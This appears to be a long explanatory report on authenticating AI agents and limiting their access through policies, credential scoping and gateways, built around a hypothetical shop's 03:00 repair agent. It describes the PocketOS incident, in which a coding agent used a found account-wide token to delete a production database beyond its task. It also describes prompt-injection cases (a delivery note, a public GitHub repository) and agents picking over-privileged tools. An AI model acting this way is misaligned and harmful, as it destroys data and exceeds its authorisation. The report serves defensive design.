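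MCP also has an elicitation feature for asking a person for more information during a task. NIST points out that an agent could use it to request a password and then impersonate the user. MCP's specification warns against requesting sensitive information this way, but the warning only works if developers follow it.

### The 03:00 agent, step by step

None of these standards provides a way to verify whether anyone asked for the session. The shop can partly solve this by requiring an alert for access. Its monitoring system would sign each alert with its own workload identity, and the authorization server would issue the agent a token only if the agent presented a valid, open alert. The shop would have to build this itself, using the standards as components.

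| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring system signs an alert about missing confirmations | The shop's own monitoring raised this alert, at this time | Whether somebody provoked the fault to trigger it |
| SPIRE checks the agent and issues a certificate | The registered program is running on a machine in the shop's cloud account | Which calls the model will choose |
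| The authorization server checks the certificate and the alert, then issues a token | The agent acts for the operations team, because of this alert | Whether anyone on the team wants this particular session |
| The agent proves possession of its key with each request | The caller is the program that received the token | Whether the request has anything to do with the alert |
| The MCP server checks the token's intended recipient | The token was not meant for some other system | Which credential the server then uses at the database |

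If the database accepts only a password, a gateway can hold the password so that the agent never has it.

The shop now has good evidence of which program is connecting and from where, and usable evidence of whom the agent acts for. It cannot show that anyone asked for this particular session, only that an alert fired and that someone had decided, perhaps months ago, that the alert should start an agent. That may be enough for counting stuck orders, but it is weaker than an engineer logging in, because anyone who can trigger the alert can start a session. If failed payments trigger it, a customer might be able to start one by repeatedly submitting invalid cards.

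### An authenticated agent with the wrong purpose

While reading the stuck orders, the agent might find a delivery note in which a customer has typed what looks like an instruction to export the whole database table. The model may treat the text as a real instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent's next call would pass every check in the table of checks, because it would come from the registered program on the right machine, with a valid token, the correct key and a real alert behind it.

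No attacker is necessary, because the agent may decide that editing order records is a good way to clear the backlog. A reader commenting on NIST's post described the gap as the difference between being authorised at the start and still being authorised as the work changes. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that iProov, which sells biometric identity checks, raised a similar concern at the Authenticate 2026 conference. Its concern was about agents that log in with a valid passkey, a private key that replaces a password, when nobody has verified their specific intent.

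Booth and colleagues asked in their concept paper how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. If the model writes a declaration of purpose for each request, an injected sentence that changes the agent's behaviour can change the declaration too. A purpose that comes from outside the model is more useful. In the shop's design, the alert determines the task before the agent reads anything, and other systems can compare each request with that task. Access policy handles the comparison, and authentication contributes only a reliable record of which task the token was for.

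Authentication doesn't prove a person's purpose any more than it proves an agent's. An engineer with a hardware key can log in and copy customer records for a competitor. But an agent's purpose can change more easily. The engineer is unlikely to start exporting data because she read an instruction to do so in a delivery note, and she could lose her job or go to prison if she did. An organisation therefore has some grounds for inferring good intentions from an employee's login, but far fewer for inferring them from an agent's.

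Authentication is still worthwhile. When an agent causes a problem, the organization can identify that agent and disable it without locking out an engineer or stopping every other agent. The organization also needs to know which agent is connecting before it can apply different rules to different agents.

### What the comments changed at NIST

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues opened a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds working examples with commercial products. Its questions were basic, including what strong authentication for an agent would consist of. Ryan Galluzzo, one of the paper's authors, said standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of work, according to Biometric Update. He put the response to the paper at around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached. The notice for his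 conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), gives the figure as over 600 formal responses.

The clearest change since then is that the project now covers consumer uses as well as the enterprise ones it began with. Consumer uses are harder because a company has little control over an agent that a customer brings and may struggle to tell it from the customer. NCCoE says it has also published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis instead of during a fixed comment period.

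The comments also shaped ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

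When an engineer types a request, it is easy to trace the agent to the person who launched it. When an alert starts the shop's agent, someone has to decide whether to treat the person who configured the alert, the person who deployed the agent or the head of operations as having launched it, because a signature doesn't show which of them that should be.

Biometric Update also reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The NCCoE plans to test them in demonstrations and finish with a practice guide, as it already intended in February.

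### Whether agents need a new kind of identity

Galluzzo said more respondents wanted standards to evolve than wanted a revolution. NIST also favours evolution. In its August post, it calls today's identity standards the foundation for future agent protocols and says organisations can already issue short-lived, narrowly limited tokens. Khoury and Cerda also support NIST's approach in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*. A majority among people who choose to respond is weak evidence, particularly when many companies have existing identity products to sell.

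A better argument for extending existing identity systems is that new ones create problems of their own. Saxe and colleagues warn that if each vendor invents its own agent identity, developers will have to build a separate integration for each, and every system will have its own security model and vulnerabilities. An organisation that already runs SPIFFE and OAuth can add an agent to them this month.

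Hushmesh, a company working on a different architecture, made the most developed case for a new one in its comment on NIST's post:

1. Existing systems can authenticate an agent, but that identity depends on the infrastructure, staff, keys and policies of the organisation running it.
2. Anyone outside who accepts the identity therefore relies on all of these too, usually without being able to check them.
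3. When agents from several organisations work together, these hidden dependencies add up.
4. Agents therefore need identifiers that link them cryptographically to the people, organisations, authority and information behind them, so that outsiders can verify the links.

The first three steps are sound, and they matter when a supplier runs the agent. SPIFFE lets two organisations accept each other's certificates, but the customer still depends on the supplier to keep accurate registrations and secure machines. The fourth step is less convincing. A verifiable link can show that a company vouches for an agent, but the customer still has to decide whether the company is careful. Hushmesh would also benefit from the change it recommends.

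SpruceID, a company that builds verifiable credentials, told NIST in *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) that its experience with such systems could be adapted to agents. These credentials are signed statements that the holder carries and a recipient can check without contacting the issuer. In *Re: Best summary of agentic identity I've seen*, a contributor to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list objects that OAuth's designs favour institutions over individuals. That could be a serious problem for someone whose personal agent deals with a bank, but it matters little when the same institution owns the agent, the database and the authorization server.

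Another comment on NIST's post argues that identity management can't simply be extended to agents, because agents are probabilistic and permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. This is correct, but the same objection applies to every proposed replacement, since a new identifier would still identify a program whose next call depends on what it has just read.

Existing standards seem sufficient for identifying an agent and recording whom it works for within a single organisation, but many organisations haven't put them into practice. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains several identity standards, says that agents and their users expect fine-grained answers from identity systems whose deployment is still maturing. A better standard won't make an organisation safer if it ignores that standard and keeps its agent's API key in a text file.

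## Access policies that limit what a connected agent may do

Once the shop's agent has authenticated at 03:00, the shop knows which program is connecting, where it is running and which alert started it. The access policy then determines what the agent may do. Even a tight policy may not limit the agent, because a policy attached to one credential doesn't restrict any others the agent can obtain.

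### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder formalised it in 1975, and organisations have struggled to follow it since. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their cloud permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed.

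An employee's access usually depends on her position. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a stricter standard for agents, whose permissions should be the minimum for the current task and should change as the task does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it picked, what arguments it passes, how much data comes back, and how much authority it hands to another agent. Access can be narrow at one level and too broad at another. For example, a shop's agent might have only one read-only query tool, but a query that returns every customer's address still gives it far more data than it needs.

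### Five ways to set permissions

Role-based access control groups permissions into roles and gives each employee the role that fits their job. These roles are coarse because nobody could set an employee's permissions for every task. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that this limitation does not apply to agents, because their tasks arrive as text that software can read.

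A token scope is a label in an OAuth token, such as "read orders", that lets an application do part of what its user may do. The scope stays the same for the life of the token. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that agents can come up with actions that no scope anticipated, and suggests limiting which resources an agent can access instead of listing its actions.

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, replaces OAuth's usual scope label with a structured description of the requested access. A program can ask to restart one named service, or to pay one named supplier up to a stated amount. The authorization server and the receiving system must both understand the description's fields, and the requester must know the details in advance.

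Just-in-time access gives an agent permission only when a task needs it and removes that permission afterwards. This limits how long the agent has access, but not how broad that access is. Ten minutes with administrator rights is a short time for a person, but an agent can do a great deal in it.

A program outside the agent can also set permissions for each task. It reads the task description, predicts which permissions the work will need, and withholds the rest.

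| Approach | What the shop's agent would have at 03:00 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Everything an operations engineer may do, including editing orders | Most of it has nothing to do with the alert |
| Token scope | "Read orders" and "restart services" | Covers every order and every service |
| Rich Authorization Request | One restart of the confirmation service, and reads of named columns | Someone must specify the repair before the agent has looked at the fault |
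| Just-in-time access | Nothing until the alert opens, then a restart permission for 15 minutes | As wide as whatever the shop approved in advance |
| Derived from the task | Whatever the software infers from the text of the alert | May leave out a permission the repair needs |

An organisation can combine access policies. For example, a role can set the outer limit on what an agent may do, the alert can narrow that limit, and the resulting token can expire after 15 minutes.

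### A policy for the 03:00 agent

The shop might write this policy for its operations agent:

| Operation | Resource | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Order number, status and time, for orders from the last 24 hours | The alert is still open |
| Read | Error counts of the confirmation service | The alert is still open |
| Restart | The confirmation service | The alert is still open, and at most twice per alert |
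| Anything else | Anything else | Refuse |

The agent can find out where orders are stuck and try the obvious repair, but it can't edit an order or restart a neighbouring service. It also can't read names, addresses or delivery notes, so an instruction a customer types into a delivery note never reaches the model.

If the confirmation service keeps its unsent messages in memory, a restart deletes them, and several hundred customers who have paid never receive a confirmation. The access policy would still allow the restart, because the agent has permission to restart the service, the alert is open and this is the first attempt. The same command would be harmless if the service saved its queue to disk.

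The shop could require the queue to be on disk, and probably will after the first time this happens, but a policy can only test conditions that someone has thought of. An engineer restarting the service by hand could make the same mistake, though she might know how the service works and save the queue first.

### What the agent can actually do

The policy covers the credential that the shop assigned to the agent. Parkinson and colleagues use the term effective authority for something larger: every operation on every resource that the agent can cause, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. If S(c) is the scope of a credential c, and c₁ to cₙ are all the credentials the agent can obtain, then:

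effective authority = S(c₁) ∪ S(c₂) ∪ … ∪ S(cₙ)

The symbol ∪ means union, so the agent's effective authority includes any operation that at least one of the credentials permits, even if the assigned credential does not.

Suppose a configuration file on the agent's machine contains an old administrator password that still works on the orders database. The agent's effective authority then includes deleting the orders table, even if the policy forbids it. Restricting the agent's assigned credential to a single column would not reduce that authority, because the agent could still use the password to do everything the credential no longer allows. To reduce it, the shop has to find and remove the password, or block its use from the agent's machine.

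"Can obtain" covers more than files. If the first credential opens a store of other credentials, those count too, as does anything they open in turn. The union also includes a tool server's own credential, to the extent that the agent can make the server use it. An administrator working out an agent's effective authority therefore has to trace everything that each credential opens.

Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub. A coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. If its user has connected it with an older type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of them with write access, and can use them in every repository the user can access. They cite a report that a malicious instruction in a public repository could lead an agent with such access to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

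The union doesn't show which permissions are dangerous together. Reading private code and posting in public are both ordinary tasks for a coding agent, and the harm in the GitHub case came from one session being able to do both. The formula also describes what systems would accept from the agent, which is usually far more than the agent will attempt.

### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion at PocketOS on 24 April 2026 closely fits the formula. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ITPro relays Jer Crane's account that the agent had encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem itself.

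*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the hosting provider Railway's version of the incident. The agent found a Railway API token on the user's machine. The token was long-lived and covered the whole account, and the agent used it in a single call to delete the production volume that stored the database. Railway's API validated the token and carried out the deletion immediately, as it would have done for a deployment script.

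The agent's task concerned the test environment, but another token on the disk let it act on everything in the account. Limiting the test credential to exactly what the task needed would have made no difference while that token was there.

When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it produced a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of what led to the call, because a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Railway's API did not require a reason for the call.

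Railway offers four levels of access to its API. The last column is an inference from how Abdelwahab describes them.

| Level | What it covers | Would it have allowed the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all its workspaces | Yes, and it did |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if the production project was in that workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Not if the owner had limited it to the test environment |
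| OAuth | What a user has explicitly granted to an outside application | Only if the user had granted that permission |

Railway offered a suitable access level, but Abdelwahab concedes that its token page didn't make clear which level to choose and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Crane says PocketOS created the token for routine domain changes and would never have stored it had he known it could delete volumes. Both explanations are believable. PocketOS left a powerful token in a file, and Railway made it easy to overlook how much access the token gave.

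Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects that a user selects. He overstates its protection when he adds that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. A narrow tool server adds a little to an agent's access without removing any that it already has, so the server would not have protected PocketOS unless someone had also deleted the old token.

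Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover the database or any backups, then restored the data, apparently in full. Crane had said the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab says the call also deleted the records of the backups, so they looked unavailable on screen, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer. In the meantime, according to Crane's account in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, car rental firms lost reservations and new signups, and some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect their cars.

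### Deletion that can be reversed

Before the incident, Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website, but none for a deletion made through the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced the same 48-hour period for the API. A deleted volume still disappears from service immediately, but Railway keeps the data until the period ends. It now delays deletion of the backups too.

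This protection works whichever token the caller uses. The data is still recoverable even if someone chose the wrong scope, forgot a token on a laptop or misjudged what the agent would do. The 48-hour delay also gives people time to act, since an engineer who is asleep for the first eight hours still has 40 left to respond.

Reversibility limits harm only under certain conditions:

- Someone has to notice in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume at 18:00 on a Friday, the 48 hours run out on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work.
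- The agent must not be able to end the waiting period itself. If its credential can also empty the list of deleted volumes, the delay protects nothing.
- The delay has to cover the operation that causes the damage. Restoring a deleted volume doesn't help when the volume is intact and the agent has deleted rows inside the database.

If an agent takes down a service, it stays down until somebody restores it, and nobody can take back data that an agent has sent to an outsider. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding operations whose misuse nobody can undo, or requiring approval for each use. An organisation could reasonably give an agent broad permissions where the organisation can reverse mistakes, and be much stricter about everything else.

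### Why permissions written in advance fit badly

An administrator may write an access policy months before a fault occurs, without knowing what will break. Allowing for every fault she can imagine usually gives the agent more access than it needs, but if she allows for only the likely ones, the agent will sometimes find the cause of a fault and have no permission to fix it.

The right permissions also depend on how the agent decides to do the work. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for preparing a report, one that processes approved records locally and one that sends a larger set to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it includes, even if the report could be prepared without them. They suggest that an agent should first look for an adequate plan that its existing permissions allow, and ask for more only if it finds none. Since the agent may have to explore before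 it can compare plans, the organisation could first authorise limited exploration and decide about changes separately.

Noyan tested whether software can determine an agent's permissions from its task. His dataset has 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. He trained a small language model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counted for one to three points depending on its risk, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points of exposure.

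Department roles alone removed 27.9% of that exposure, and roles combined with the trained model removed 84.4%. This suggests most of the permissions a role grants are irrelevant to any particular task. However, the measure also counts needed permissions that the model removed by mistake. At the settings Noyan recommends, 21% of test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, rising to 23% with the role limits added.

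Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks missing a permission, and a precision of at least 0.90 in the permissions granted. No setting met both conditions. One likely reason is that his permissions were too coarse. A single permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the remaining excess risk, and no classifier can separate harmless reads from dangerous ones if they share a label. The method also relies on the task description being trustworthy, so an attacker who can write part of it can influence which permissions the agent gets.

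### Permissions that cost something to hold

Parkinson and colleagues propose adjusting permissions while the agent works. The agent always has a small baseline and can borrow more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each loan expires, after 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in their example, and uses up a budget at this rate:

cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w)

Here w is the power of each borrowed permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration). The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking. The multiplier s depends on how close the session has come to a forbidden combination of three things: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change systems or send data out. It is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. The system always refuses the third, even if the agent has since given up the permission that brought in the first or second.

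In the worked example, a coding agent that has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, must fix a failing build. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 points a minute. Write access to a public repository adds the second element of the combination, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 points a minute. An agent that reads first and adds write access for only the last six minutes uses 93 points, including a small penalty for the second request, compared with 240 for an agent that holds both permissions for 20 minutes.

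These figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration, and whether a real model would respond to the prices is unknown. The limits would hold even if the model ignored the prices, as long as the agent can act only through the system that issues the permissions and has no other route, such as a forgotten token on a disk.

An agent that could read the shop's full order records and restart the service would have the forbidden combination, because delivery notes are untrusted input, names and addresses are sensitive data, and restarting a service changes a system. The policy for the 03:00 agent avoids this by withholding the notes and the personal details.

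Agents don't reliably choose the less powerful tool on their own. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Parkinson and colleagues report that six of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time across 544 scenarios where a weaker tool would have been enough. Training can reduce the problem. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Tu and Tu trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to complete them without excess authority, which cut excess-authority errors on 500 new tasks from 4.56% to 0.79%. They present training as a complement to enforced limits. Training makes an agent less likely to misuse a permission but doesn't remove the permission.

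### Limits that get lost on the way

A correct policy can lose some of its conditions before it reaches the system that applies it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient. If the credential lists only the permission "send mail", the mail service will accept a message to anyone. The shop would make the same mistake if its token contained only the permission "restart services", without the service's name or the limit of two.

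Delegation can also multiply a limit. Suppose the shop's agent passes the repair to two other agents and tells each that it may restart the service twice. Together they can restart it four times, even though neither exceeds its own limit. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before acting. Checking what remains and reserving it must happen in one step, or two agents could both claim the last restart.

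Ibrahim and Li require each delegation to be narrower than the one before it, so no agent can pass on more access than it received. They also attach conditions to a delegation, such as expiry after ten seconds, and the system rechecks them at every request.

### Authority over things the agent creates

An agent can also gain authority by taking a permitted action. If the shop lets its agent create a temporary server to test a repair, the new server may come with its own credential for other parts of the cloud account. The agent's combined permissions then grow during the task, even though nobody has changed the policy.

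Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, imagine an agent that may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The payment is correct, but the supplier delivers a machine that carries an administrator credential. Every check on the purchase passes because the checks cover only the transaction, not the machine delivered. A more detailed request, such as a Rich Authorization Request, wouldn't help if the supplier delivers something more powerful than the agent asked for.

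They propose treating delivery and use as separate decisions:

1. A trusted intermediary receives the new resource and keeps it in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
2. The intermediary asks the provider what the resource can really do, and treats unclear answers as grounds for refusal.
3. It compares the result with the task's limits, counting everything else the agent has already acquired.
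4. If the resource fits, the agent gets a reference to it and never sees the credential itself.

Cloud providers already place some limits on what an agent can create. Amazon's cloud requires one permission to start a server and another to give that server a particular role, so an agent with only the first can't create a server with more permissions than the agent has. Zhu and Wang want the same rule to apply across providers and to cover free resources. Their examples include an agent that signs up for four free workers when its task allows one, and a refund that returns the money but leaves the credential working.

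In tests, Zhu and Wang's system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They wrote the sequences themselves, so the results show that the software follows its rules but are weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar cloud service. Their proofs assume that every new resource passes through the intermediary and that the provider describes it truthfully.

### What strict limits cost

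A narrow policy makes some work slower or impossible, which is one reason organisations grant too much. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the cost in August 2026 with a test they call Boundary-Bench. They ran 12 coding agents, each a fixed pair of a model and the program around it, on the 89 command-line tasks of an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each pair attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

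- Open access gave the agent administrator rights, an unrestricted network and a writable filesystem.
- The middle level removed only the administrator rights.
- The strictest level combined a fixed list of permitted internet addresses, a filesystem that was mostly read-only and a full lockdown of privileges.

The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex, Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and the other four models in Terminus-2.

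| Model | Success, open access | Success, no administrator rights | Success, strictest level | Change from open to strictest, in points | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | −7.1 | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | −9.7 | +29.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | −11.2 | +18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | −11.6 | +33.0% |
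| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | −12.3 | +34.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | −15.4 | +35.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | −15.7 | +23.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | −16.5 | +34.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | −17.6 | +46.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | −17.6 | +30.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | −18.0 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | −18.3 | +21.4% |

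Every pair did worse and cost more under the strictest level, though the size of the changes varied widely. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose to more than two and a half times the original. The ranking deserves little weight because three attempts per task are too few to measure small differences reliably, and a model's result depends partly on the program around it.

The strictest level changed network, filesystem and privilege restrictions together, so the test can't separate their effects. The middle level does isolate the effect of removing administrator rights. Averaged over the 12 pairs, success was about 74% with open access, 61% without administrator rights and 59% at the strictest level, so most of the loss occurred by the middle level.

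Part of the loss was unavoidable because the strictest level blocked seven of the 89 tasks. Six required the agent to write to protected system directories, and one needed a file from a site outside the permitted list. Davidovich and colleagues found a working solution under that level for the other 82 tasks, but success on them still fell by between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

Refusals rarely made agents give up. Among the 2,051 runs at the strictest level with complete records, about a third were refused at least once, most often by the network. On the solvable tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong answer rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. So an organisation can't rely on a refusal to stop an agent, and an agent that continues has more time to come across a credential that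 nobody meant it to have.

The figures may not apply to the shop. Installing software and compiling code need administrator rights and downloads far more often than counting orders does. The agents also didn't know about the policy until an operation failed, whereas a company could tell its agent the rules beforehand. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents' work but didn't test how well they stop attacks.

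The study's most practical finding is that an organisation can predict which tasks a policy will make harder. For 50 tasks, the benchmark's own solutions still worked under the strictest level, and the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The shop could run a similar check by having an engineer try the usual repair on a staging copy with exactly the agent's permissions. If she can't finish it, the agent will probably struggle too.

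## Gateways between the agent and the production system

The shop's policy includes conditions that its production systems can't check. The orders database can limit the agent's account to three columns, and the cloud provider can limit it to restarting one service, but neither has any record of whether the alert is still open or how many restarts the agent has used. The shop can check both conditions at a gateway between the agent and production. How much of the policy a gateway can apply depends on how much of each request it can read.

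### Four kinds of gateway

A network proxy relays connections. It can read where each one is going and how much data passes, but encryption normally hides the content.

A bastion, the intermediate machine through which engineers already log in, handles shell sessions. Privileged-access gateways are commercial products that do the same job for shells and databases, with more checks. Some read each command or query, while others decide whether to allow access only when the session opens. According to HashiCorp's *Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI*, its Boundary gateway is the second type and records shell sessions so staff can replay them. HashiCorp presents checking only at the start of a session as an advantage, because inspecting every request can add complexity as agents become busier.

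An API gateway sits in front of a programming interface and reads each call, including its arguments, so it can allow a restart of one service and refuse a restart of another.

An MCP gateway sits between the agent and one or more MCP servers and reads the name and arguments of each tool request. It can also edit the list of tools the agent receives. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes a proxy that leaves forbidden tools off this list, so the model never reads about them, and also checks the tool calls.

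| Gateway | What it can read | What it could refuse at 03:00 | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | The destination of each connection | Connections to anything except the orders database and the cloud API | A command to delete a server, because it goes to the same address as a restart |
| Privileged-access gateway | Who opens a session on which system and, in some products, each command or query | A shell on the payments server, or any new session after the alert closes | Whatever a permitted script does once it is running |
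| API gateway | Each call and its arguments | A third restart, or a restart of any other service | Queries that the agent sends straight to the database |
| MCP gateway | Each tool request and its arguments | Every tool except the order count and the restart | Whatever the tool's server does next with its own credential |

Product names don't reliably show these differences. Ping Identity's *Configuring Agent Privilege*, for example, describes a single "AI Gateway" that handles MCP tools, connections to model providers and traffic between agents. A buyer learns more by asking which parts of a request the product reads and which it can refuse.

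An MCP gateway with two narrow tools is probably the best fit for the shop because it covers both the database and the cloud API. If an agent needs a shell, a privileged-access gateway that reads commands would be better.

### A brokered restart

A gateway can also act as a broker, which means that it holds or fetches the production credential and carries out the request itself. The shop's restart would go like this:

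1. The agent asks the gateway to restart the confirmation service. It attaches its own token and proves possession of the matching key, but it has no credential for the cloud API.
2. The gateway checks the token and reads from it which agent is asking and which alert the session is for.
3. It consults the policy. The alert must be open, the service must be the right one, and the agent must have used fewer than two restarts. If any check fails, the gateway refuses, gives the agent a reason and records the refusal.
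4. If all checks pass, the gateway counts this restart against the limit and records its decision.
5. It fetches a credential from a vault, a system that stores secrets or creates them on demand. The credential works for a few minutes and permits only restarts of this service.
6. The gateway sends the command to the cloud API with that credential.
7. It removes any secrets from the response, returns the rest to the agent and adds the outcome to the record.

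If the gateway logs its decision before sending a command, such as a restart, and logs the outcome afterwards, a crash in between leaves a recorded decision with no recorded outcome. An engineer can then check whether the restart happened instead of assuming that it didn't.

Vendors have demonstrated similar arrangements on their own systems. In Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026), a security analyst used a chat window to send an agent to investigate a server. Okta's software exchanged her login for a token naming both her and the agent, then issued a short-lived certificate for a shell session. A gateway, the only network path to the server, handled the certificate so that the agent never had it in readable form. The software created an account on the server for the session and deleted it afterwards. The analyst had a shell on the server 37 seconds after starting in her browser.

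This was a demonstration in the vendor's lab, so it shows that the parts work together but not how often they fail. Okta points out that the token could not have existed without the analyst, so the shop would need a different first step, such as the signed alert, for an agent that starts at 03:00.

### Keeping the production credential from the agent

An agent that holds a password can reveal it as well as use it. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) argue that this is the basic flaw in giving agents secrets through files or environment variables. A malicious instruction in a document could make the agent print the password, send it elsewhere or pass it to an unsuitable tool. They propose a local broker that carries out web requests and shell actions for the agent. They have built a prototype and planned an evaluation, but report no results.

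*Agent Authenticator* (2026) adds that agents start other programs, which the agents' safeguards don't monitor. Those programs may also have access to secrets available to the agent. Telling the model to keep a password confidential doesn't help if another program on the same machine can read the password.

With a broker, an intruder who takes over the agent can only send requests to the gateway. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement in a healthcare deployment. An audit there had found secrets in shell settings, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The team moved the secrets into a sidecar, a small separate program beside each agent, which adds the key to outgoing requests and limits their number, size and destination.

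But an intruder may still do harm with the requests that the gateway allows. If the agent can read whole order records, a malicious delivery note can get the agent to read them without any password. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test in which an agent completed an authenticated call without holding the credential, and concludes that most of the remaining risk lies in matters such as least privilege, authorising individual actions and human approval. The test was modest, since it used the authors' own account and made only read-only requests to outside services.

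An agent may also find credentials that the gateway doesn't manage. HashiCorp demonstrates Boundary with an agent that repairs a broken web service. Boundary injects the shell credential, so neither the agent nor its operator ever has it. But one of the agent's first commands prints the service's environment file, which in the demonstration contains a port number and a message. On many real servers such a file contains a database password, and the agent would then have a credential that Boundary doesn't manage. HashiCorp's claim that the agent resolved the fault without any exposure of credentials is true of its demonstration, but a customer would have to check for other credentials on the server.

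### Checking every operation

Complete mediation is the principle that a system should check every operation on a protected resource, every time. A gateway can fall short of this principle in at least three ways.

An agent may be able to bypass the gateway by using another tool that does the same thing. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected two agent programs to a gateway and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with a built-in tool, without going through the gateway. The software therefore includes a check that reads an agent's configuration and fails if it finds overlapping tools. Removing a tool doesn't close every network route to the database, so the remaining routes need separate controls.

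A gateway that approves a shell session only when it opens may check too rarely, since the agent may then run hundreds of commands. Okta's demonstration addresses this on the server, where rules for `sudo`, the command that grants administrator rights, limit what the agent can run. The model reliably refused to read the file of password hashes. When asked to analyse a program's memory, which sounds like ordinary forensic work, it agreed after a few attempts, but the `sudo` rules blocked the command. The rules worked because they didn't depend on whether the request sounded reasonable, though someone at Okta had to think of the restriction beforehand.

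The object may also change between the check and the use. A gateway might approve a write to `report.txt`, but the name could point to a different file by the time the write happens. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that identifies the actual object before deciding, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

### What a permitted command will do

Even a gateway that reads every request may not be able to tell what a request will do. Suppose the shop later allows its agent three more operations:

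- It may run a maintenance script called `clear_backlog`. The gateway reads the name, but the effects depend on the contents, which a developer may have changed yesterday. If the agent can edit the script, it can put anything it likes behind a permitted name.
- It may call a stored procedure, a program kept inside the database, to release stuck orders. The gateway reads one short call. The procedure might update three orders or delete three thousand.
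- It may deploy a new version of the confirmation service. The deployment succeeds at 03:10, and a scheduled job in the new version emails every customer at 09:00. The gateway checked the deployment, but nothing passes through it when the emails go out.

Restarting the service has the same problem on a smaller scale, since whether it destroys unsent confirmations depends on where the service keeps them.

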